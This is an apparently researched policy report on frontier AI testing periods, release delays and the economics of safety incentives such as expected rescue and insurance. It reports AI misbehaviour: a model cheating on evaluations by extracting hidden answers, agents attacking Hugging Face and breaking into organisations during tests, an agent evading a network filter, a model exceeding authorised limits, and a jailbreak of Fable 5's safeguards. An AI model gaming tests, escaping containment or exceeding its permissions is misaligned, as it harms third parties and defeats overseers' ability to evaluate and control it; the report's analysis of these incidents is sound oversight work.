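*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, has the most extensive list of testing periods. Miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6 and checked only some of the entries. METR's posts on GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 agree with it. The table adds details from developers and testers, and a dash marks missing information. Besides METR, the testers include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks.

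| Model | Outside tester | Time | What the tester received or examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier version of the model |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with access four weeks before release | The model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist |
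| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week each | An early version (UK AISI) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | The model's reasoning and assurances from OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | – |
| | CAISI | One week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – |
| | CAISI | One week | – |
| | Apollo | – | Two pre-release versions |
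| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release versions |
| | UK AISI | – | Safeguards, but not a full test of the final configuration |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US government, UK AISI and private groups | "Weeks" | Safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | – | The final model, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning |
| | UK AISI and Apollo | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | – | – |

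The European Union's code of practice says that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. METR first had access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, and spent three of those four weeks on its evaluation. Every other period with a stated length in the table is shorter. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the recommended minimum. Anthropic may still have followed the recommendation, because a developer's own staff may test for much longer than outsiders do.

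Outside evaluators' time with new models has varied rather than steadily declined. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week for GPT-4.5 to three for GPT-5, then fell to two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI had less time with Claude Opus 4.6 than it had with its predecessor less than three months earlier. Some of these models were small updates, which may need less testing. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5.

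A more serious problem is that the table includes only models with a published or approximate duration. Its only Google entry is Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, which outsiders tested for "a number of weeks", and it has no entries for Meta or xAI. If companies that test less also publish less, the table's average makes the industry look more careful than it is.

### What more days would buy

The number of days a developer spends on testing is a poor measure of its effort, because automated tests finish sooner when run on more chips. OpenAI says it tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 more intensively than those of any earlier release. It used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for jailbreaks, or ways to get around the safeguards. The same work would take a thousand chips about 29 days.

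Some evaluations needed more time. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. A few extra days of testing after the last change would have been more useful than a longer test of an earlier version.

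In another case, the main obstacle was cheating by the model rather than a lack of time. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11 hours, excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these estimates reliable, but still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

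METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's bad behaviour. But it warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might just be better at hiding them. To tell the difference, testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which conventional testing before release doesn't provide.

The testers also depend on the companies. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. This avoids the conflict of interest that made pollution auditors in Gujarat unreliable, but developers still supply the access and computing credits. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post on GPT-5.6 and to block any conclusion based on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should still not treat the evaluation as formal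 oversight.

### Clauses that tie safeguards to rivals

OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025 and first applied it to o3 and o4-mini, the models released days after the Financial Times report. The framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

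OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The last condition prevents it from copying a careless rival. If two developers followed the clause, neither could justify becoming the less careful of the two by pointing to the other. A third developer with almost no safeguards could still give both a reason to weaken theirs, and the main protection would then be each company's own estimate of the overall risk.

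Companies also interpret their own voluntary frameworks, and no outside body has the authority to settle what those frameworks mean. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts claimed that the company had not put in place the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for such a model, but OpenAI disputed that the framework required them in that case. In July experts raised similar doubts about OpenAI's internal use of its models.

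In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

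The new condition follows the logic of race models in which only a leader can safely wait. Its weakness is that Anthropic has to judge its own lead. A company that underestimates its lead may decide that a pause is pointless when it could safely have waited. The old promise did not depend on that judgement, but Anthropic abandoned it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Before the launch, government testers, private groups and Anthropic staff had spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at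 Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, still found a way round some of the safeguards.

When the US government learned of Amazon's report, it ordered export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 remained available only to a limited number of vetted American organisations.

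Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic denies this, saying that every model it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. CyberScoop also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as far from cutting-edge, but adds that the report convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks were close. The evidence that this jailbreak was dangerous is therefore weak, although officials may have reasonably feared the next one.

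During the suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government more access to important new models before release.

The company believes that no amount of testing could make a model immune to jailbreaks. If so, a release decision has to depend on how serious the remaining jailbreaks are, which the industry has no agreed way to measure. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. Under such a standard, a jailbreak that exposes nothing new would probably not justify withdrawing a model.

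### The delay of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Fable 5 order, OpenAI showed its GPT-5.6 models to the government before releasing them. At the government's request, it then limited the 26 June launch to a small group of partners, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, puts the number of partners at about 20. The government's national security concerns came from the White House's cyber and science offices, according to Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

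OpenAI had found no reason in its own tests to hold the models back. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of them, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack, so it stayed below the framework's critical level. The Commerce Department approved the public launch after CAISI ran more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. The government thus added testing that OpenAI would not have done before a full release, though OpenAI had planned to keep testing its safeguards anyway.

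Accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI says only that it shared its partners' names with the government, whereas Kundu reports that officials had to approve customers case by case. The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, citing *Wired*, reports that OpenAI sent a list and received feedback. The June executive order made cooperation voluntary, but a developer that had just seen Fable 5 go offline had good reason to treat government requests as mandatory.

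OpenAI agreed to restrictions on GPT-5.6's release because it considered this the quickest way to a wider release. It objected that such restrictions keep the best tools from companies and cyber defenders, and said they should not become the long-term default. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), the government had not settled what role it wanted in release decisions. Without a published standard like the one the FDA set for Covid-19 vaccines, outsiders cannot tell which test result would have kept GPT-5.6 off the market.

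### Delays and pauses by the developers

Two months earlier, in April 2026, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations without a government order, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The limited release gave defenders such as Mozilla a head start before similar models became widely available. In the final month before its June launch, Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards.

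OpenAI's delays in August came after its agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test in July. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened its security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Reuters reported the same day that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. So both the attack and internal test results gave OpenAI a reason to wait.

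OpenAI also put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

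OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the delay. A limited number of organisations received it first, and OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. The company said it had added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the public version used tools, at a "significant compute cost". It also said its tests suggested that Astra misbehaved less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

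On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then suspended other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Both explanations involve incidents with agents, not competition or a lack of money. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

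According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He did not have to prove that safety was the only reason, and a company may prefer to cite safety rather than admit that a model was not good enough.

Delaying a model's release does not prevent accidents like those of the summer, which happened during tests and training. A longer testing period could even give a badly contained agent more time to do damage, so pauses in training and tool use matter as much as delayed launches. Developers can also benefit from a model before they sell it. The Next Web reported that on 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released.

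### What prompted each decision

| Decision | Most likely cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests compressed, May 2024 | A launch date set by leaders, perhaps with Google in mind | Unnamed employees; OpenAI denies cutting corners |
| Shorter tests at OpenAI, April 2025 | Rivals | Unnamed sources; OpenAI cites automation |
| Claude Mythos Preview restricted, April 2026 | Internal test results | Anthropic's account, supported by the vulnerabilities users fixed |
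| Claude Fable 5 suspended, June 2026 | Government order after Amazon's finding | Strong on the cause, weak on the danger |
| GPT-5.6 limited, June 2026 | Government request | Strong, though accounts of the terms differ |
| GPT-6 Astra delayed and training paused, August 2026 | An incident and internal test results | OpenAI's account and a well-documented attack |
| OpenAI's training paused, September 2026 | One or more incidents | Press accounts differ on which |
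| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Internal test results | A press report |
| Muse delayed by September 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Zuckerberg's account |

Only the two reports of hurried testing cite rivals as a direct cause, and none of the cases provides good evidence that a shortage of cash changed a release date. Either factor may have mattered more than these cases show, because a company is more likely to announce that it delayed a release for safety than that it launched early for money, and outsiders usually learn of a shortened test only if an employee complains.

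### Why companies in a race held models back

All of the 2026 delays came from companies with close rivals and very large computing bills. This is consistent with the argument that competition and heavy spending lead companies to release early, because a delay shows only that something else outweighed those pressures at the time. OpenAI might have delayed Astra for three months if it had had no competitors, and might not have delayed it at all if its agents had never attacked Hugging Face.

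A profit-seeking owner could also have chosen most of these delays. In the earlier example, waiting 27 days costs the owners about $0.18 billion and an accident costs them $20 billion, so the wait breaks even if it lowers the chance of an accident by 0.9 percentage points. A developer whose agents have just attacked another company could easily expect new safeguards to lower that chance by more.

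Another possible motive for delay is fear of government action. After the Fable 5 order, developers knew that officials could take a model offline within hours, which made a voluntary delay look more appealing. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic asking for details of their security the day before OpenAI announced Astra's delay. Her letter probably came too late to cause the decision, but a company preparing to go public would have had extra reason to avoid another scandal.

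Some delays may have been good publicity, since a warning that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises its power. This explanation is most plausible for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to prominent partners. It fits GPT-6.1 Astra poorly, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and the press broke the news.

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some of their training, and a rival's pause may have made it easier for either company to wait. Rivals' pauses cannot explain OpenAI's caution in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's agent had escaped its network filter, and OpenAI still shelved its next model.

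## Which findings carry over to frontier AI developers

No AI developer has admitted to shortening its tests because it expected the state to rescue it, and none is likely to. The concern comes from an analogy with banks and other industries, which depends on four premises:

1. Developers or their lenders expect the state to rescue them or limit what they owe.
2. This lowers the loss that the people who decide on a release expect to bear.
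3. The size of that loss affects how long a company tests its products, and not only how much financial risk it takes.
4. Nothing else, such as regulation, reputation or the convictions of staff, makes up the difference.

If all four are true, developers test for less time than they otherwise would.

### Who has made the argument

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, protected firms may "cut corners on safety standards", but the evidence "remains mixed". The report cites two sources for the warning and one for the doubt. "Mixed" accurately describes the banking research, in which the end of one guarantee made savings banks safer and the Landesbanken riskier. But the word overstates how much evidence there is on product testing, which researchers have hardly studied.

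The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave the public unprotected. A loan guarantee for AI developers would raise the same problem, because nobody could measure its effect on safety testing until the government had granted it.

Trout argues that charity hazard can arise only if an AI accident would be large enough to force the government to respond and the industry seems too important to abandon. He considers the first condition met until researchers can rule out dangers such as AI-assisted biological attacks. He thinks the second is increasingly likely, because administrations of both parties have treated AI as vital to security and the economy. Even so, he considers other problems more serious than expected rescue, chiefly the race for market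 share, too little safety research, the industry's shared reputation and overconfident founders.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes, as in banking, giving AI companies stricter obligations as they become more important to society, so that none becomes "too big to fail". All of these works argue from theory or from other industries, and none has data on whether expecting a rescue has led an AI developer to shorten a test.

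### Whether developers expect help

The White House has ruled out a bailout, and the rising cost of insuring Oracle's debt suggests that lenders are not counting on one. But charity hazard does not require a bailout. Trout points out that a government may also contain an accident, compensate its victims, or help the industry recover with cheap loans and contracts. Any of these can spare the company a cost. His brief look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggests that such help was limited there, although the companies responsible did rely on the government's emergency services and funds.

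Reliance on a few models could make governments more likely to rescue a developer. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that a flaw in one widely used model could disrupt finance, health care and other sectors at the same time. A government would then want to get the model working again, but it could do this under new owners, in which case the old owners would gain nothing from the rescue.

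Trout also argues that anyone who expects a public backlash after an accident should consider a bailout less likely. After the Fukushima accident, for example, Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years instead of protecting the industry's profits. Suppose the owners in the earlier model see a 50% chance of rescue if there is no backlash, and believe that half of all accidents would cause a backlash that rules a rescue out. Their overall chance of rescue is then 25%, and they test for 4.0 months instead of 3.2. But a backlash does not always rule out a rescue, because a government can both rescue an industry and punish it. After 2008, the United States supported its banks and then imposed stricter rules on them.

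### The $20 billion test

Owners can avoid part of a loss without the state's help if their company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay all the damages it owes. Trout tested whether AI developers are judgment-proof by asking whether each could pay $20 billion in damages. He chose this amount because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company.

His figures date from mid-2025, and the leading start-ups are much larger now. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg News, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion that month. In August a source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion.

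| Developer | Trout's figures | Could it pay $20bn, according to Trout? | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Net assets in the hundreds of billions each | Yes | Still large and profitable |
| OpenAI | Value $300bn; revenue $3.7bn in 2024 | Only if investors provided more money | Seeking a $1.4tn valuation; revenue near $70bn a year |
| Anthropic | Value $60bn; revenue about $2bn a year | Probably not, unless investors stayed calm | Revenue above $65bn a year |
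| xAI | Value $80bn; revenue $0.1bn a year | More likely than most start-ups, thanks to Elon Musk's wealth | Owned by SpaceX |

Twenty billion dollars has fallen from 6.7% of OpenAI's value to 1.4% of the value it is seeking, and from ten years of Anthropic's revenue to less than four months. Both companies could probably raise the money after an accident of that size. But neither valuation nor revenue is cash on hand, and an accident might frighten investors just when a developer needed them. It is less clear whether xAI could raise the money, because a parent company does not usually have to pay its subsidiary's debts.

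The larger problem is that the test measures what insurers can cover, which may be far less than the harm. Fukushima caused more than $200 billion in damage. If an equally costly accident also destroyed 90% of a developer's $1.4 trillion valuation, the remaining $140 billion would not cover the damage. The leading developers are therefore probably no longer judgment-proof for accidents that insurers could cover, but still are for the worst ones.

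### What the people who decide stand to lose

A company's growth does not by itself make its owners more careful. If a developer grows tenfold, and the owners' loss from an accident and the monthly cost of delay also grow tenfold, the best release date stays the same.

How much care a company takes also depends on which kind of failure its owners fear. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company can go bankrupt because of an accident or because it earns too little. If accidents are the main threat to its survival, the company may take even more care than society needs. If low profits are the main threat, it takes less care than its limited assets alone would explain. Trout thinks low profits are the main threat for most AI start-ups, since falling behind a competitor is a more immediate danger to them than a rare disaster.

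The effect of state support would then depend on what it covered. A promise to rescue a developer if demand fell, but not after an accident, could lengthen testing by easing the pressure to launch. If the promise applied only after an accident, that pressure would remain and the owners would have less reason to be careful. A general belief that the government will not let a company fail combines both promises, so theory does not show whether it would lengthen or shorten testing.

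Founders may not think about rescue at all. Someone who considers an accident almost impossible will release early whether or not the state would help. Trout argues that competition tends to favour such people, because the developer most willing to build powerful agents quickly probably also underestimates the danger most. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents. This is an intuition rather than a finding, but if it is right, the results from banks overstate how much an expected rescue would change AI testing.

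### From financial risk to product testing

Banks and AI developers also take risks for different reasons. A bank's owners profit directly from risk because risky loans earn more interest. A developer that shortens its tests gains only time, and often does not know how much risk it has added. A guarantee that leads bankers to seek out weak borrowers will not necessarily affect AI developers as strongly.

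Oil and gas wells are a closer comparison, because neglected wells can pollute land and water. In a 2019 study that Trout cites, Judson Boomhower examined a Texas insurance requirement that made it harder for producers to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. Small firms' environmental record improved substantially and their production fell, while most large firms' production did not change. This supports the premise that owners take more physical precautions when they have more to lose. It also suggests that the effect on AI would be strongest among developers with little money. The comparison is weaker for AI testing, because testers are looking for dangers that nobody has yet described, while oil companies already know how to seal a well.

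### What else could make up the difference

Customers put some pressure on developers to test. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells other companies access to its AI system, which they use to build products. These companies bear costs when the system is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the developer can recover part of its safety spending through higher fees. Competition among these customers generally raises the developer's safety spending. This is consistent with the models of AI races, which describe competition between developers. Customer pressure protects outsiders only if harm to them costs the customers money.

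Employees can also exert pressure, because developers depend on staff who can easily leave for a competitor. In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine learning researchers thought safety research should have a higher priority. In November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit unless the directors who had dismissed Altman resigned, and he soon returned. But they used that power to restore a chief executive rather than to delay a model. Two respondents to the survey by Saeri and colleagues offered opinions about competition, without evidence about a particular release. One expected it to push companies into releasing models even when they privately knew that serious harm was likely. The other thought small nudges from government could help developers cooperate to calm the race.

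Even strong pressure from customers or staff, which adds to what a company loses after an accident, would not eliminate moral hazard, because an expected rescue would still reduce that loss. Only a compulsory testing period longer than the owners would choose could remove the effect on release timing, and no American or European rule sets one for frontier models. The delays of 2026 are compatible with moral hazard, because developers might have waited even longer if they had been certain that nobody would rescue them.

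### How AI differs from the industries studied

| | Banking | Medicines | Airliners | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval before release** | For the bank, seldom for each loan | Required | Required, with many checks by the manufacturer's staff | Required | Routine in China for many public services; elsewhere mostly voluntary tests |
| **Accident statistics** | Plentiful | Many reports, but incomplete | Few crashes, many recorded incidents | Very few serious accidents | Some incidents, no catastrophe |
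| **Product cycle** | Continuous lending | Years | Years | Decades | Months |
| **Can the company reverse a release?** | Only slowly, as borrowers repay | It can stop sales | It can ground the fleet | It can shut the plant, but contamination remains | It can switch off a hosted model, but not recall downloaded weights |
| **Do owners share the worst harm?** | Mainly as a financial loss | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if the catastrophe is global |
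| **Who holds the expertise?** | Banks and supervisors | Companies and regulators | Mostly manufacturers | Operators, regulators and insurers | Mostly developers |

The differences weaken the comparison between banks and AI developers when it comes to expected rescue. German bankers could estimate their chances of rescue from many past cases, but no government has yet rescued a frontier AI developer. An AI company's owners might also suffer the worst harm themselves, which no bailout could prevent. Expecting a rescue may still affect AI developers in the same direction as banks, but the banking estimates are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

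The evidence on cash shortages carries over to developers that depend on investors. The findings on idle equipment carry over less well, because a developer can use its chips for other work while it tests.

Short product cycles make racing a greater concern in AI than in most other industries. A month's delay uses up about 17% of the lead for a model that stays ahead for six months, but less than 1% of the remaining protection for a medicine with ten years left on its patent. AI developers also have no approval deadline that holds their competitors back equally. Developers can switch off a hosted model more easily than an airline can replace its fleet, which makes a mistake less damaging if they notice it in time. But the *International AI Safety Report* notes that a flaw in a widely used model can affect many users at once, and that the damage may be practically irreversible.

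Whether the findings on regulatory independence carry over depends on the country and the kind of evidence. The research on drug deadlines has little bearing on American AI policy, because the United States has no general approval process for AI that a deadline could rush. The 737 MAX is a better comparison, because most of the people who understood the plane worked for Boeing, just as most of the people who understand a new AI model work for the company that wants to release it.

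A lack of accident statistics makes regulators more dependent on developers. Nuclear regulators can require operators to estimate the probability of certain accidents and keep it below a set limit. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this was not yet typical for AI in 2025, and even a model that passed existing tests could be unsafe. A regulator that cannot calculate the risk itself has little basis for rejecting the developer's estimate.

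### A catastrophe that no rescue could undo

If an AI system killed everyone, no government would be left to rescue the developer and no owner would be left to benefit. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that governments are themselves judgment-proof against such risks. Expected rescue might therefore seem to have no bearing on the worst case.

The expectation of a state rescue can still make a global catastrophe more likely if the same tests protect against both ordinary accidents and a catastrophe. Suppose that an untested model has a 20% chance of causing an accident that costs the owners $20 billion, and a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe that they count as a $1 trillion loss. As before, each month of testing removes about 39% of both risks and costs $0.2 billion. The owners then test for 5.4 months, which leaves a one in 7,500 chance of catastrophe. If they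 expect the state to cover half of the ordinary loss, they test for only 4.6 months, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 50%, to one in 5,000, even though the rescue could never cover a catastrophe.

The effect disappears if each danger has entirely separate tests, and it depends on the owners taking the catastrophe seriously. But state support could also matter by keeping a weak developer in business. In several models of AI races, an additional competitor makes everyone less careful.

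Having more developers can also increase the danger, even when all of them mean well. Trout cites the unilateralist's curse, described by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. If many people can each take a harmful step alone, the one who most underestimates the harm may take it, and everyone is affected. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a catastrophic model to be safe, the chance that at least one releases it is about 23%. This can happen even if no developer expects a rescue, so removing moral hazard would leave much of the worst danger in place.

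### Aid with testing conditions

A government could make its support depend on testing. A grant or loan guarantee would then reward a developer for waiting, as long as the support did not also depend on an early launch. Operation Warp Speed partly worked this way, because Pfizer's purchase contract depended on FDA authorisation.

A testing condition on state support deters a company from skipping the test only if losing the support would cost it more than the delay. In the earlier example, a guarantee that cuts the interest on $60 billion from 8% to 6% saves the borrower $1.2 billion a year. With the guarantee, each month of delay costs it $0.5 billion. Losing the guarantee for a year would therefore deter it from skipping a two-month test, which costs $1 billion in delay, but not a three-month test, which costs $1.5 billion.

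Governments may also fail to enforce the condition, because officials may be reluctant to withdraw aid from a developer important enough to receive it. The aid would then become a soft budget constraint. An independent body could decide whether the developer had met the condition, and the state could pay in stages so that it never had to recover a large sum. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests funding newcomers so that a few established companies do not dominate the market, but new competitors could also intensify a race.

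### A fee that rises with risk

Trout proposed in 2024 that developers pay the government before a catastrophe happens, since no court could make them pay afterwards. His compulsory programme would cover every developer whose models exceeded a computing-power threshold, adjusted for the efficiency of the developer's methods. It would charge an indemnity fee for each training run, based on experts' estimates of how likely various disasters were and the government's estimates of the harm they would do. For a disaster that left nobody to compensate, the fee would work as a tax on risk.

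Experts might guess carelessly, and developers would want the estimates to be low. The programme would therefore use a survey method, the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how others will answer it, and experts are paid more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. Under Trout's proposal, the programme would also ensure that most of the experts were independent, punish collusion, and possibly ignore a developer's own estimates when setting its fee.

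The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to those with many contributors. Under the formula, known as quadratic financing, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, but it would add nothing to $4 million from a single developer. This encourages competitors to share the cost of research that benefits them all.

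Whether the fee would lengthen testing depends on when the government sets it. Under Trout's proposal, developers would pay for each training run according to a scale that might change only once a year. Such a fee could discourage a dangerous run, but it would not reward another month of tests on a finished model. A fee set at release and based on the remaining risk would reward those extra tests. In the starting case, where an accident would do $180 billion of harm to outsiders, the fee would be $3.6 billion after 4.6 months of testing and $0.36 billion after 9.2 months. The owners would then choose to test for 9.2 months, which is the best length for everyone combined.

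Nobody can measure the remaining risk that precisely. Trout acknowledges that both the survey method and the funding formula need more testing. He still prefers them to a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who would have courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that signal a risk of catastrophe. Trout argues that courts would struggle to estimate the connection between a smaller accident and that risk, and that companies might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to improve safety.

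### Mandatory insurance and its critics

In his 2025 article, Trout proposes compulsory private insurance. Existing policies almost certainly exclude many of the worst accidents, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. He argues that a law that only required broad coverage of about $100 million would change little, because insurers would concentrate on small claims. The largest companies would meet the requirement through captives, which are insurers they own.

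He recommends a narrower law for the few most advanced developers. It would require at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and forbid the use of captives. Insurers told him they might charge 6–10% of the insured amount for a few hundred million dollars of cover. He expects no ordinary insurer to offer much more than $500 million, so developers would have to form a mutual like the one nuclear operators own. If they refused, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

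Premiums alone would put little pressure on a large developer. At a premium of 10%, cover of $2 billion would cost $200 million a year. A 20% discount for better testing would save $40 million, about what the owners in the starting case lose in six days of delay. The insurer would have more power if it refused cover until the developer had completed certain tests, because the developer could not legally operate without insurance.

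The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff doubt this would work, based on their research into cyber insurance. Insurers have struggled to judge how secure a particular company is. Some have also reduced claims by hiring lawyers who kept damaging information hidden, which protects the insurer but not the public. Trout replies that insurers could still charge by the scale of a company's operations, which would discourage excessive activity even if it did not reward careful testing. He also favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, because legal manoeuvring would then be less useful.

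The record of cyber insurers partly supports Trout's argument. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but insurers paid out only 32.4% of the premiums they collected that year. Insurers did much worse with dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long closures during the Covid-19 pandemic, and AI may produce more such surprises. Nuclear insurance has a mixed record too, because the accident at Three Mile Island happened even though the operators already had liability insurance.

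An advantage of a mutual insurer is that its members understand the technology and would share the cost of each other's mistakes. But they would also be competitors with a common interest in low premiums and easy tests. Trout would require the mutual to have a high financial rating to discourage underpricing, but a rating agency would judge whether the mutual could pay its claims, not whether a model was ready for release.
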